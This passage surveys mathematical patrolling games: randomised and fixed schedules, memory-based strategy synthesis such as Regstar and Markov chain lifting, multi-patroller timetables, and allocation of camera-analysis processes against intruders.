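The plan also works with more targets. Suppose n equally valuable targets have attack length d, and a closed route visits each of them exactly once. Alpern and colleagues prove that a patroller who follows this route from a random starting point stops an attack with probability d/n (or 1, if d exceeds n). This equals the upper bound from counting visits, so no patrol can do better. *Continuous Patrolling Games* (2020) gives a similar result for attacks at any point along a network of paths, if a closed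 tour can cover every path exactly once.

If the patroller can reach any target in one step, hiding often adds little protection. With five doors and a two-step break-in, it raises protection from 0.390 to 0.400. If d divides n, it adds none, because the clock schedule already reaches the bound. Hiding also adds no protection for patrollers on Lin's perimeter, but it simplifies their schedule. Hidden patrollers can set out at equal intervals after a random first departure, while visible ones have to randomise throughout the patrol.

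Hiding can matter much more when the patroller's movements are restricted. Alpern and Katsikas (2019), in *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, recall that New York City assigned a uniformed police officer to every subway train in the 1970s. At first, the officers walked back and forth through the ten cars. If moving to the next car took one time step, a mugger who waited in an end car for the officer to leave had 17 steps before the officer returned.

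In a second paper, *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas (2019) study a patroller who returns to a base between visits and chooses each move based only on the current position. The intruder waits at a target and sees the patroller only when the patroller is there too. With ten targets and a two-step attack, a hidden patroller can stop 10% of attacks, but a visible one can stop only 2.6%. As the number of targets grows, the ratio of the hidden patroller's success rate to the visible one's approaches four. The intruder does best to start the attack in the second step after the patroller leaves, because the patroller is certain to be at the base in the first step, ready to return, but may be at another target by the second. The paper suggests that police wear uniforms mainly to deter attacks, which its model leaves out.

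### An intruder who chooses when to leave

In the game that Kempe and colleagues study, a thief gains α per unit of time at a target, but only by leaving before the patroller arrives. The patroller takes one unit of time to travel between any two targets and, on arriving, always spots a thief who is there.

Suppose the patroller visits a target exactly once every T units of time. The intruder arrives at a random point between two visits, so the chance of staying for time t without a visit is 1 − t/T. The intruder's expected gain is

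αt × (1 − t/T)

This is highest at t = T/2, where it equals αT/4. The intruder therefore stays for half the gap between visits and escapes half the time.

Let f = 1/T be the share of all visits that go to this target. The intruder's best expected gain there is α/(4f). The defender wants this gain to be the same at every target, so f should be proportional to α. If we scale the values to add up to 1, each target's share of visits should equal its value, and the intruder's best expected gain is 1/4 at every target.

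For example, suppose three fields are an hour apart and a thief can steal crops worth $200, $100 and $100 an hour from them. The scaled values are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the patroller can visit the fields in exactly these proportions by repeating the sequence 1, 2, 1, 3. The thief does best by staying one hour at field 1 or two hours at either of the others. In each case, the thief has an even chance of escaping with $200, so the expected gain is $100, a quarter of the $400 total.

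To keep the starting point secret, the defender chooses one of the four positions in the sequence at random and delays the first visit by a random fraction of an hour. If the thief finds out where the patroller is, the expected gain quadruples. The thief can arrive just after a visit and stay for almost two hours at field 1 or almost four at field 2, gaining nearly $400 either way.

The rule applies only if no target is worth more than all the others combined. If one is, the patroller should wait there before moving on. For two targets, Kempe and colleagues give 2(√(α₁/α₂) − 1) as the best waiting time at the more valuable one. With values of 0.8 and 0.2, this is two units of time. A full round then takes four units, and the intruder's expected gain is 0.2 at either target, less than the usual 1/4.

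### Why even spacing is best

Kempe and colleagues explain the advantage of even spacing with the waiting-time paradox. If buses leave exactly every 15 minutes, a passenger who arrives at a random time waits 7.5 minutes on average. If they leave just as often but at completely random times, the average wait is 15 minutes, because the passenger is more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one. For the same reason, an intruder who arrives at a random time has longer on average before the next patrol when visits are unevenly spaced.

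The table compares three ways to visit a target once every three steps on average.

| Gaps between visits | Average time until the next visit | Intruder's best stay | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75α |
| Alternately 2 and 4 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 0.75α |
| Alternately 1 and 5 | 2.17 | 2.5 | 1.04α |

No spacing can reduce the gain below 0.75α. The chance of a visit during the intruder's stay is at most the average number of visits in that time. An intruder who stays for half the average gap therefore escapes with probability at least 1/2 and gains at least αT/4 on average, where T is now the average gap. The shares of visits and the scaled values both add up to 1, so at least one target gets a share no larger than its value, and the intruder gains at least 1/4 there on average.

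Surprisingly, gaps of 2 and 4 are as good as even ones. Kempe and colleagues prove that the same holds whenever a target's longest gap is at most twice its shortest. The shortest gap is then at least half the average gap, so an intruder who stays for half the average gap can meet at most one visit. The chance of meeting it is 1/2, as with even spacing. Staying longer does not help, because the patroller is certain to return by the end of the longest gap, and the chance of escape falls too quickly for the extra time to make up for it. With gaps of 1 and 5, an intruder who stays for 2.5 steps escapes often enough to gain more than with even spacing.

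### Building the sequence

This tolerance is useful because exact spacing is often impossible. Values of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 would require visits every two, three and six steps, which is impossible, as the earlier example with those attack lengths showed. Kempe and colleagues prove that no sequence for these values can keep every target's longest gap below twice its shortest. They show how to achieve a ratio of two for any set of values:

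1. For each value, find the nearest powers of 1/2 above and below it. For 1/3 these are 1/2 and 1/4, and for 1/6 they are 1/4 and 1/8. A value that is already a power of 1/2 stays as it is.
2. Take two values that are not powers of 1/2. Raise one and lower the other by the same amount until one of them reaches a power of 1/2. Choose the direction at random, with probabilities that keep each average equal to the original value. Repeat until at most one value is not a power of 1/2.
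3. Build a sequence for the new values. Find targets whose values add up to 1/2, give them every second visit, and divide the remaining visits by the same method. If one target's value is above 1/2, give it every second visit and some of the rest.
4. Start the sequence at a random point.

For visit shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the second step gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 with probability 1/3, and 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8 with probability 2/3. The first set of shares corresponds to the sequence 1, 2, 1, 3, and the second to 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 3. On average, target 2 gets 1/3 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 3/8 = 1/3 of the visits, as required.

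The defender draws one sequence and keeps to it, so an intruder might work out which one. If the intruder knew the defender was using the longer sequence, the expected gain at target 3 would rise from 1/4 to 1/3, even if the starting point stayed secret. Kempe and colleagues therefore have in mind a patrol of a day or a few days, short enough that the intruder cannot learn the sequence from earlier visits.

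A single sequence with the right shares avoids this weakness. Kempe and colleagues could guarantee one only if they allowed the longest gap to be three times the shortest. Frisch, Hann-Caruthers and Vahidi Ferdowsi (2019), in *Quasi-Regular Sequences*, reduced the ratio to two for any finite number of targets. They repeat several sequences in suitable proportions and add short connecting pieces where needed. In this example, playing the two sequences one after the other is enough:

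1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 3

Target 2 gets four of the twelve visits, with gaps of 2 and 4, and target 3 gets two, with gaps of 4 and 8. Frisch and colleagues also prove that when every target needs only a small share of the visits, the gaps can be almost equal. As a result, if all the attack lengths are long enough, there is a schedule that lets one patroller stop every attack even when the sum of 1/d is close to 1, well above the general threshold of 5/6.

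### The golden-ratio schedule and independent visits

A simpler method comes close to the optimum without rounding. The defender divides a circle into arcs, one for each target, with lengths proportional to the targets' values. A pointer starts at a secret random place and advances by about 0.618 of the circle at each step (exactly (√5 − 1)/2, the golden ratio minus 1). The patroller visits the target whose arc the pointer lands on. If targets 1, 2 and 3 have arcs of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and the pointer starts at 0.1, the sequence of visits begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1.

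The golden ratio is the hardest number to approximate with simple fractions, so the pointer does not come close to retracing its path after a few steps, and the visits stay well spread out. Each target has at most three different gaps between visits, and their lengths are consecutive Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the previous two).

Kempe and colleagues state that the intruder's gain under this schedule is at most 0.6% above the optimum, with the worst case at a target worth about 16% of the total. That limit is correct for targets worth up to 38% of the total, but the proof leaves out a case for more valuable targets. A direct calculation shows that the intruder can gain up to 2.4% more than the optimum for those targets, with the worst case at about 46%.

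An even simpler method is to draw each visit independently, with probabilities equal to the scaled values. But this often produces long gaps. When there are many targets of small value, the intruder's gain approaches 4/e times the optimum, or about 47% more. For the values 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the results are:

| Schedule | Intruder's best expected gain | Excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve-step sequence | 0.250 | 0 |
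| Golden ratio | 0.255 | 1.8% |
| Independent visits | 0.338 | 35% |

The golden-ratio schedule is therefore a good choice if the values change often and the defender does not want to build a new sequence each time. Like any fixed route, it depends on secrecy, because every visit an intruder sees narrows down where the pointer could be.

This analysis assumes that catching the intruder undoes the damage, which is not true of poaching. If the patroller visits at even intervals and a poacher plans to stay for half the time between visits, the poacher's expected gain is 1/4, but the defender's expected loss is 3/8 because it includes animals killed before the patroller arrives. Kempe and colleagues find that the same schedules are still optimal, since the poacher's best plan has not changed.

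### When finding the intruder takes time

Some attacks, such as planting a listening device or installing malicious firmware, do harm until somebody discovers them. Mellor and colleagues minimise the expected time to discovery at the site where it is longest. Their intruder cannot see the patroller, so they average over all possible starting times for the attack. Klaška and colleagues have a similar aim, but their intruder watches the patroller and picks the starting time that makes the expected time to discovery longest.

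In this model, a patroller who reaches a site must still search it to find the intruder. If the intruder is there, the search detects them at a rate λ, so discovery takes 1/λ hours of searching on average. Suppose first that travel takes no time. The patroller can then switch between sites so quickly that each site gets a constant share r of the search effort. The expected time to discovery at a site is 1/(rλ), and the best plan makes this time equal at every site. Each site's share is therefore inversely proportional to its detection rate, and the expected time to discovery is the sum of 1/λ over all sites.

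With detection rates of 1, 1 and 2 per hour, for example, the shares are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. The site that is easiest to search gets the smallest share, and the expected time to detection is 2.5 hours at every site.

Mellor and colleagues also prove that devoting a constant share of effort to a site is better than searching it in bursts. Let g be the expected time to discovery for an intruder who is at the site at a given moment. It falls while the patroller is away, because the next search is getting closer, and rises during a search, because less of that search is left. Over a full cycle, the average of 1/g is rλ, however the patroller divides up the searching. The average of a positive quantity is never less than 1 divided by the average of its reciprocal, so the average of g is at least 1/(rλ). The two are equal only if g is constant, which requires constant effort.

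This rule and Kempe and colleagues' rule, in which visits are proportional to value, both make all targets equally attractive to the intruder. The rules look different because every visit succeeds in Kempe and colleagues' game, so targets differ only in value, while the sites here matter equally and differ only in how hard they are to search. Mellor and colleagues leave sites of unequal importance to future work, but the two rules are easy to combine if travel takes no time. If an undetected intruder causes damage α per hour, the expected damage at a site is α/(rλ), so its share of the effort should be proportional to α/λ. If an intruder at the third site above caused four times as much damage per hour as at the others, that site would get half the effort instead of a fifth.

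### Regular rounds with travel times

When travel takes time, the patroller can no longer divide attention continuously. Mellor and colleagues study rounds that repeat indefinitely, mainly simple cycles, which visit every site once, and sweep cycles, which go up and down a line and search at each site in both directions. For a simple cycle, the best route is the shortest one that visits every site and returns to the start. If a round takes c hours, of which the patroller spends x searching a given site and y = c − x elsewhere, the expected time to discovery at that site is

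1/λ + (y/c) × (1/λ + y/(1 − e^(−λx)) − y/2)

The first 1/λ is the searching time needed to find the intruder, and the rest is the time that passes while the patroller is elsewhere. A search of length x misses the intruder with probability e^(−λx). Short searches miss too often and waste time on travel, but long ones leave the other sites unsearched for too long.

For three sites that are all an hour apart, each with a detection rate of 1 per hour, the best simple cycle searches each site for 2.23 hours. The expected time to discovery is 5.33 hours, compared with 3 hours if travel took no time. If the detection rate doubles, the best search time falls to 1.36 hours and the expected time to discovery to 3.54 hours. When journeys are longer, the best search time is also longer, but the patroller spends a smaller share of the time searching. With two sites and a detection rate of 1 per hour,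 the patroller spends 36.5% of the time searching each site if they are an hour apart, and 27.7% if they are three hours apart.

The best type of round depends on the layout. In the examples below, the detection rate is 1 per hour, and the figures are expected hours to discovery.

| Layout | Simple cycle | Sweep cycle | Another pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sites, all 1 hour apart | 5.33 | 5.66 | |
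| Three sites in a line, 1 hour apart | 5.93 | 5.66 | |
| Site 1 is 10 hours from site 2, which is 0.1 hours from site 3, all in a line | 14.67 | 14.08 | 14.01 (1, 2, 3, 2, 3) |
| Four sites in a ring, in two distant pairs | 21.37 | | 16.53 (1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4) |

Mellor and colleagues prove that the best sweep cycle always beats the best simple cycle on a line, because a simple cycle has to pass the middle sites on the way back without searching them. In the three-site line, the sweep spends more time at the ends than in the middle, because the patroller is away from each end for longer stretches. But the last two rows show that neither type is always best. When sites form distant clusters, going round one cluster twice before making the long trip to the next can be better. With the two distant pairs, this cuts the time to discovery by 23%.

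These figures also depend on keeping the patroller's position secret. In the example with three sites an hour apart, an intruder who knew when the patroller was leaving a site could start at that moment, which would raise the expected time to discovery from 5.33 hours to about 9.4.

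## Planning patrols when moving between targets takes time

Regular rounds work well only while the patroller's position stays secret. If an intruder can watch the patroller, the defender has to randomise the route. A patroller who walks or drives can only move to neighbouring places, so the planner needs a map whose nodes are the targets and any junctions between them, and whose edges are the permitted moves, each with a travel time. Each target has an attack length d, and an attack on it fails if a patroller arrives and detects the attack within d time units.

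*Regstar* (Klaška, Kučera and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the intruder learns the patroller's next destination as soon as the patroller sets out. This is sensible when anyone can see which way a police car turns, but it changes which plans are good. In the three-door example with a two-step break-in, an intruder who sees the guard turn towards one door attacks another, so only the guard's second visit can stop the attack. That visit can protect only one of the two other doors, so the best possible protection is 1/2. The guard achieves it by never checking the same door twice in a row, which was an inferior rule when the next door was secret. The clock rule now gives no protection, because when the guard heads for door 3 in an even step, the guard cannot check door 1 until the next even step, which is too late. A planner who moves a schedule from one model to the other should therefore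 recalculate its protection.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

Every map has an optimal strategy, but finding it can take too long. If there are n targets, and each attack takes n steps and each move takes one, then complete protection requires a closed route that visits each target exactly once. Deciding whether such a route exists is NP-hard.

Near-optimal plans are hard to find for the same reason. If n visits in a row cover all n targets, and so do the n visits that start one step later, the last visit must return to the first target, completing a closed route through every target. On a map with no such route, at least one of the two stretches misses a target, so an intruder who picks one of the two starting times and one of the n targets at random succeeds with probability at least 1/(2n). A fast method that always came closer than 1/(2n) to the optimum could therefore be used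 to determine whether the route exists. With 50 targets, 1/(2n) is one percentage point, so the argument does not rule out fast methods with a coarser guarantee.

If attack lengths differ, even deciding whether one patroller can stop every attack is PSPACE-complete, a result that Klaška and colleagues credit to Ho and Ouaknine. The problem is therefore as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Researchers believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. A schedule that stops every attack may take so long to repeat that nobody could write it down.

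Brázdil and colleagues nevertheless give a method that always finds a δ-optimal strategy, for maps where each move takes one step. In outline:

1. Round the probabilities. A small change to an optimal strategy's probabilities changes its protection only slightly, so the method considers only multiples of some small fraction.
2. Summarise what the patroller may do next. For an attack that starts now, all that matters is how likely the patroller is to reach each node within one step, two steps and so on, up to the longest attack length. After rounding, there are finitely many such summaries.
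3. Look for a strategy that always matches one of the summaries with enough protection, whatever has happened so far.

The number of summaries and the computing time grow exponentially with the size of the map and the attack lengths. The computing time grows only polynomially as δ shrinks.

Regstar's developers proved that a patroller with finite memory can also get as close as desired to the optimum when edges have different lengths. They start with an optimal strategy and call two histories similar if they end at the same node and offer almost the same chance, within δ, of catching an attack on any target by any deadline. When a history becomes similar to an earlier one, the patroller forgets everything since the earlier one and continues from there. This happens at most once during an attack, so it reduces protection only slightly.

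The proof does not give a useful estimate of how much memory to use. It bounds the number of dissimilar histories by n(1/δ)^(dk), where n is the number of nodes, d is the longest attack length and k is the number of targets. For the three doors and δ = 0.1, the bound is three million, although a clock with two positions was enough in the original game.

### When a sparse map costs nothing

Removing edges from the map never helps the defender but sometimes does no harm. Brázdil and colleagues classify the maps on which a patroller can do as well as on a fully connected one. They assume that every node is a target, that each move takes one step, and that the number of targets with each attack length is a multiple of that length. They also assume that the intruder sees where the patroller is, but not where the patroller will go next.

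The condition follows from the earlier argument about wasted visits. A strategy that reaches the upper bound can visit each target only at fixed times, d steps apart. At each of those times, the chance of a visit must be the same wherever the patroller has just been. The map must therefore allow a timetable in which the same number of targets are due at every step and the patroller can go from any target due at one step to any target due at the next. With such a timetable, the patroller reaches the bound by choosing at random among the targets due at each step.

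Six targets with attack length 3 can be split into three pairs. The patroller visits one target from each pair in turn, so each target needs moves only to the two targets in the next pair. This uses 12 of the 36 possible moves, counting staying put as a move. In general, n targets with attack length d need only n²/d of the n² possible moves. When d = n, these moves form a single ring. The earlier example with attack lengths 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 needs 17 of 25 moves, because the two loops run at different speeds and the patroller must be able to switch between them at any point.

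### Positional strategies

On maps that fail this test, the simplest plan is a positional strategy, which gives each node a fixed set of probabilities for the next move. Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni searched for good positional strategies with mathematical programming. The variables are the probabilities, and the constraints require enough protection for each target from each position. The chance of reaching a target within several moves is a sum of products of these variables, so the constraints are non-linear and become harder to handle as attacks get longer. Basilico and colleagues also considered strategies that base the next move on several recently visited nodes, but Klaška and colleagues report that these required so much computation that the Basilico group's experiments were limited to positional strategies.

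A short corridor shows how much protection a positional strategy can lose. Three targets stand in a line, one step apart, and each attack takes four steps. A patroller who walks from end to end and back returns to each end every four steps and stops every attack. At the middle target, this patroller has to remember which end comes next, while a positional patroller has to choose at random. An intruder who sees the positional patroller set out for one end attacks the other, and the patroller has only one chance to get there in time. The best positional strategy chooses each end half the time and has a protection of 1/2, half that of the patroller who remembers.

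Memory also helps when the patroller has to randomise. Klaška and colleagues give an example with the same layout, except that the middle is only a junction and the damage grows until the patroller arrives, by 1 per step at the first end and by 2 at the second. Any fixed schedule allows expected damage of at least 8. The best positional strategy goes to the first end about 30% of the time and reduces the expected damage to 7.7. A patroller who remembers the last end visited can reduce it to 6 by always going to the second end after the first, and tossing a coin to choose the next end after the second.

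### Regstar

Regstar looks for strategies with a small memory by improving random ones. The planner gives each node m memory states. For each combination of node and state, the strategy has a set of probabilities for the next node and the next state. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with random probabilities.
2. For each target and each move the patroller might be starting, calculate the chance of detecting an attack that begins at that moment. The algorithm works backwards from the target and merges routes that start in the same place and take the same time. This avoids listing every route, of which there may be exponentially many.
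3. Find the attacks with the highest expected damage, and calculate how a small change in each probability would affect them.
4. Change the probabilities in the direction that raises protection, make each set add up to 1 again, and return to step 2 until the improvement becomes negligible.
5. Repeat from many random starts and keep the best result.

Step 3 accounts for several of the worst attacks together, because countering only the worst one can make another nearly as bad. The calculation assumes the intruder can see the patroller's memory state, so an intruder who sees less cannot do more damage than calculated.

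The previous best method, published by Klaška and colleagues in 2018, required every edge to have the same length, so planners had to break long roads into short pieces. A test on 30 random maps with ten targets each compared it with the new method, Regstar. For 50 starting strategies, Regstar took about 100 to 200 seconds on every map, while the older method exceeded the 1,600-second limit on all the maps with the longest distances. When both methods finished, their strategies protected the targets about equally well.

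A larger test used 18 cash machines in Montreal, worth between 180 and 200 each, with detection probabilities between 0.8 and 1. The older method would have needed more than 3,000 extra nodes for this map. The table shows the results of 100 runs of Regstar for each memory size.

| Memory states per machine | Best protection | Average protection | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (positional) | 64 | 57 | 5 seconds |
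| 2 | 75 | 70 | 79 seconds |
| 3 | 80 | 77 | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 81 | 79 | 21 minutes |

The fourth state adds little and more than triples the computing time. Even the best plan leaves an expected damage of roughly 100 to 120, because one patroller cannot do much to protect 18 machines spread across a city. Klaška and colleagues argue that 20 to 30 targets is large enough in practice, because a single patroller gives too little protection beyond that.

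Memory was more useful in office buildings, where the patroller had to keep returning to the corridor. Each floor had stairs at both ends and ten offices worth 100 each, and the patroller detected an attack with probability 0.9 per visit. Attacks took 100 time units in the one-floor building, 200 in the two-floor building and 300 in the three-floor building.

| Memory states per node | One floor | Two floors | Three floors |
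|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (positional) | 27 | 32 | 29 |
| 2 | 41 | 37 | 32 |
| 4 | 47 | 53 | 44 |
| 8 | 52 | 59 | 56 |
| Average time per run with 8 states | 2 minutes | 9 minutes | 25 minutes |

These are the best results from 200 runs, and typical runs did much worse. With three floors and eight states, only 1% of runs came within 10% of the best result. In another test, the attack time on one floor was just long enough for a perfect round of all the offices. Regstar found such a round with four or more states, but in fewer than 20% of runs.

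### Faster synthesis and changing maps

Brázdil, Klaška and colleagues (2022), in *On-the-fly Adaptation of Patrolling Strategies in Changing Environments*, made the search faster and more reliable. Regstar tracks the effect of every probability through the whole calculation. The newer version calculates these effects in a single pass back from the final score, as programs for training neural networks do. For the two-floor building with eight states, this cut the calculation time from 186 seconds to 0.06 seconds. The newer version also adds random noise to its early changes, and its results cluster close to the best one found, so it needs fewer starts.

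This speed allows a defender to recalculate a patrol when a road closes. On a map of 15 locations in Vancouver, one improvement step took 110 milliseconds on average. But switching between two good plans can create an opening for the intruder. Suppose a patroller goes round three targets, with two time units between neighbours and an attack length of 6. A patrol in either direction stops every attack. However, if the patroller is going clockwise and a road closes just before they would have used it, they have to turn back and go anticlockwise, and they reach the third target one time unit too late to stop an attack already under way there.

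Brázdil and colleagues reduce this risk by starting the search from the old strategy instead of a random one. They tested this by removing one edge from the Vancouver map and running 400 improvement steps. Starting from the old strategy gave an average protection of 42.1, with 1.3 extra expected damage from an attack during the switch. With random starts, the figures were 40.9 and 34.5. When the map changed a lot, random starts sometimes gave better long-run protection but left targets much more vulnerable during the switch.

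Gradient methods can also do worse than a simple route. Klaška and colleagues tested one on airport maps with three terminals and equally important gates, aiming to minimise the longest expected time to discovery. On the largest map, with 91 nodes, its strategies were on average about 33% worse than a fixed tour of all the gates, and even the best was 20% worse. The search had stopped at random strategies that no small change could improve. A planner should therefore also calculate how well a good fixed tour protects the targets, and keep the better plan.

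### Markov chain lifting

*Deceptive Stochastic Patrolling via Markov Chain Lifting* (John, Díaz-García and colleagues, 2026) also gives one location several internal states. A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its current one, so a positional strategy is a Markov chain with one state per location. Lifting adds states that look the same to an observer. A patroller in the middle of a corridor can then be in a "heading left" or a "heading right" state, with different probabilities for the next move. The method starts with an optimised positional strategy and adds states without changing how often the patroller makes each move overall.

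The main example is a corridor with four locations in a line. The patroller makes a sixth of all visits to each end and a third to each of the two middle locations. The measure is the average number of moves before the patroller reaches an intruder, when both start at random locations chosen in proportion to these shares. The best positional strategy averages 25/6, or about 4.17, moves. With two states for each middle location, the patroller can sweep from end to end, which averages 47/18, or about 2.61, moves.

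The advantage grows with the length of the corridor. For n locations, the averages are:

- positional: (2n² − 4n + 9)/6
- lifted: (4n² − 5n + 3)/(6(n − 1))

With 20 locations, this is 121.5 moves compared with 13.2. A positional patroller keeps turning back at random, so it takes a long time to reach the far end.

However, a quick sweep is not necessarily a good defence. The sweep in this example is completely predictable, and an intruder who starts at one end just as the patroller leaves has six steps before the patroller returns. John and colleagues therefore also measure the chance of catching an intruder who sees the patroller's location and chooses the best target. They use an average of three states per location on two real maps.

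| Map | Attack length | Positional | Lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 police locations in San Francisco, all moves allowed | 13 minutes | 17.3% | 18.1% |
| The same locations, only moves of up to 4 minutes | 13 minutes | 7.3% | 9.4% |
| 18 locations inside a building at the University of Coimbra | 159 seconds | 6% | 26% |

Extra states help most on sparse maps, as in Regstar's tests. In a building, the patroller's last few moves determine which rooms the patroller can still reach in time, but they matter little for the next move when all locations are close together.

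The 26% figure assumes that the intruder cannot see the patroller's internal state. In a corridor, anyone who has seen the patroller's last two positions can work out the direction, so a watchful intruder may face a lower chance of being caught. John and colleagues also see an opportunity for deception. An intruder who records the patroller's moves and assumes a positional strategy will estimate the original positional strategy, however long the record, and so expect a 6% risk of being caught in the Coimbra building. This helps the defender only if the intruder makes that mistake. A defender planning for the worst case should calculate protection separately for each internal state and use the lowest figure, as Regstar does.

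### Patrolling a perimeter

On a perimeter, remembering even just the direction of travel makes a difference. Suppose robots spaced five segments apart patrol a closed fence, and a break-in takes four steps. The robots move together, continuing in the same direction with probability q or turning round with probability r = 1 − q. The intruder can see their positions and direction but does not know their next move.

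As in the earlier perimeter example, robots that never turn round leave one segment unprotected, while robots that turn too often rarely reach more distant segments. The two weakest places are the segment that a robot is leaving and the one two places behind it, where the chances of detection are:

- at the segment the robot is leaving: 2q³r + 4q²r² + 3qr³ + r⁴
- two places behind: q⁴ + 3q³r + 2q²r² + 2qr³

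The two are equal at about q = 0.58, where the robots detect 56.2% of attacks at the weakest segments. Robots that ignored their direction and went either way with equal probability would detect 50%. The same calculation works for longer fences, but the number of routes to add up grows quickly unless the planner merges them as Regstar does.

The robots have to turn at the same moment, using shared random numbers that the intruder cannot see. If each robot decided alone, the gaps between them would soon become uneven.

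### Coordinating several patrollers

With several patrollers, it is usually easier to split the map into regions with one patroller each than to treat all their positions as one large state and apply the methods for a single patroller. Even three identical patrollers at different machines in the Montreal network can be in 816 combinations of places, before counting their memory or the time they spend on the road. With separate regions, the intruder will attack the worst-protected one, so the planner should move targets between regions until the expected damage is roughly equal in all of them.

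The layout determines whether splitting is also the better plan. Suppose three patrollers guard twelve sites in a ring, one step apart. If they follow each other round the ring at equal distances, each site gets a visit every four steps. If they each walk back and forth along their own four neighbouring sites instead, the sites at the ends get a visit only every six steps. Splitting is far better when two patrollers guard two pairs of sites, with one step between the sites in a pair and ten between the pairs. Each site then gets a visit every two steps, compared with every eleven if both patrollers make the full round.

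Mallya, Sinha and Vachhani (2025), in *ε-Optimal Multi-Agent Patrol using Recurrent Strategy*, prove that a team needs only a repeating timetable when no strategic intruder is involved. Their aim is to limit how long sites wait between visits, either at worst or on average, with more weight on important sites. For any plan, however irregular, they construct a repeating one that is at most slightly worse. They first delay some departures so that all of them fall on multiples of a short interval D, while keeping their order. They then take part of this timetable and repeat it. Rounding the departures raises the cost by at most a factor of 1 + ε, where

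ε = D × (1/shortest travel time + 2/shortest waiting time)

Here, the shortest waiting time is the smallest non-zero wait on any arrival under the original plan. If both times are 60 seconds and D is one second, ε is 5%. A smaller D makes the result more precise, and ε does not depend on the number of patrollers or the size of the map.

The result does not carry over to patrolling games in general, because an intruder who learns a repeating timetable can strike during its longest gap. But Mallya and colleagues allow the planner to set a maximum wait for each site. If every wait is shorter than the site's attack length and detection is perfect, all attacks fail even if the intruder knows the whole timetable. The planner should set the limits slightly below the attack lengths, because waits in the repeating timetable may exceed the limits by a factor of up to 1 + ε.

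### Choosing a method

A planner can work through the options in this order, starting with those that are easiest to carry out:

1. **Look for a fixed timetable that returns to every target within its attack length.** If detection is reliable and such a timetable exists, it stops every attack, and the patrollers need neither randomness nor secrecy. This works for any number of patrollers, but the search may be practical only on small maps.
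2. **If patrollers can reach every target in one step, use a clock schedule.** It can handle millions of targets and many patrollers. For one patroller, a sparser map is just as good if it has all the moves that the timetable needs. If the intruder can see the next destination, the planner has to recalculate the protection first.
3. **On a closed perimeter, space the patrollers evenly and have them turn round together at random.** They need to remember only their direction.
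4. **On other maps with one patroller and up to about 30 targets, use gradient-based synthesis.** Start with one memory state per node and add more until protection stops improving noticeably. Two or three may be enough on a well-connected map, while buildings and corridors may need four to eight. If the patroller cannot keep track of a memory state, use the best result with one state.
5. **With more targets or several patrollers, divide the map into regions of at most 30 targets and plan each one separately.** If the regions form a ring, compare the result with a shared route.

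## Applying the method to camera surveillance

A large camera network can produce more video than its operator can analyse in real time, so the analysis software has to switch between streams. The general model fits this problem well. Each video stream is a target, and each image-analysis process is a patroller that can analyse any stream in any time step. A visit is the analysis of one image, and the detection probability p is the chance that the software detects a break-in from that image.

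In 2018 Brázdil and colleagues tested their clock schedule on an imaginary network with three types of camera. Analysing an image takes 0.1 seconds and p is 0.7.

| Value | Cameras | Break-in time | Attack length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 7,000,000 | 20 seconds | 200 steps |
| $130,000 | 500,000 | 2 minutes | 1,200 steps |
| $400,000 | 300,000 | 15 minutes | 9,000 steps |

The operator runs 6,000 processes, which together analyse 60,000 images a second, or one image per camera every 130 seconds on average. The tests also covered networks with up to three times as many cameras of each type, still with 6,000 processes. The largest had 23.4 million cameras, about a tenth of the 245 million professionally installed cameras that the research firm IHS counted worldwide in 2014.

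### Where the processes go

For the smallest network, the upper bound on protection is $311,528, which leaves an expected damage of $88,472. To reach it, the operator would divide the processes as follows:

| Value | Average visits per break-in (Q) | Processes | Average time between visits | Chance of detecting a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.165 | 5,764 | 2.0 minutes | 11.5% |
| $130,000 | 0.456 | 190 | 4.4 minutes | 31.9% |
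| $400,000 | 1.375 | 46 | 10.9 minutes | 77.9% |

About 96% of the processes watch the least valuable cameras but still miss most break-ins there. There are many of these cameras, and an intruder can defeat one quickly. One process can look at 9,000 cameras during a 15-minute break-in but only 200 during a 20-second one. Looking at every camera once in the time a break-in takes would require 35,000 processes for the least valuable cameras and 34 for the most valuable.

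The first 179 processes reduce the expected damage of an attack from $400,000 to $100,000 by watching only the 800,000 more valuable cameras. The other 5,821 reduce it by just $11,528 more, because any further improvement requires extra visits to all seven million of the less valuable cameras. By the end, one more process reduces the expected damage by about $2.

Slowing intruders down is an alternative to adding processes. If better locks doubled the break-in time at the cheapest cameras to 40 seconds, the expected damage would fall to about $77,200. Matching that with more processes would take about 5,700 of them, so the choice depends on the price of seven million locks. *A Stochastic Surveillance Stackelberg Game* (John, Díaz-García and colleagues, 2023) gives methods for choosing physical defences and a patrol strategy together.

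### When a schedule beats simple randomisation

The clock schedule divides the least valuable cameras into 35,000 sets of 200. Each camera's turn comes once every 20 seconds, so a 20-second break-in always includes exactly one turn. At each turn, a process checks the camera with probability 0.165. Nearly all the most valuable cameras are certain to be checked once every 15 minutes, and are checked a second time with probability 0.375. In all the networks tested, the schedule came within $1 of the bound, and solving the equations took less than a second on an ordinary computer.

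Brázdil and colleagues compared this with simple randomisation, in which the operator makes a new random choice of cameras in each step, using fixed probabilities that protect all the cameras equally well. Simple randomisation gave protection $157 to $740 below the bound. The gap was largest in the smallest network, where the expected damage was less than 1% above the minimum.

The gap is small because, as with the 101 doors earlier, most targets get so few visits that repeated looks are rare. As long as Q is at most 1, the schedule misses a break-in with probability 1 − pQ, and simple randomisation misses it with probability of about e^(−pQ). The two are almost equal when Q is small:

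| Average visits per break-in (Q) | Missed by the schedule | Missed by simple randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.165 | 88.5% | 89.1% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 70.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 49.7% |
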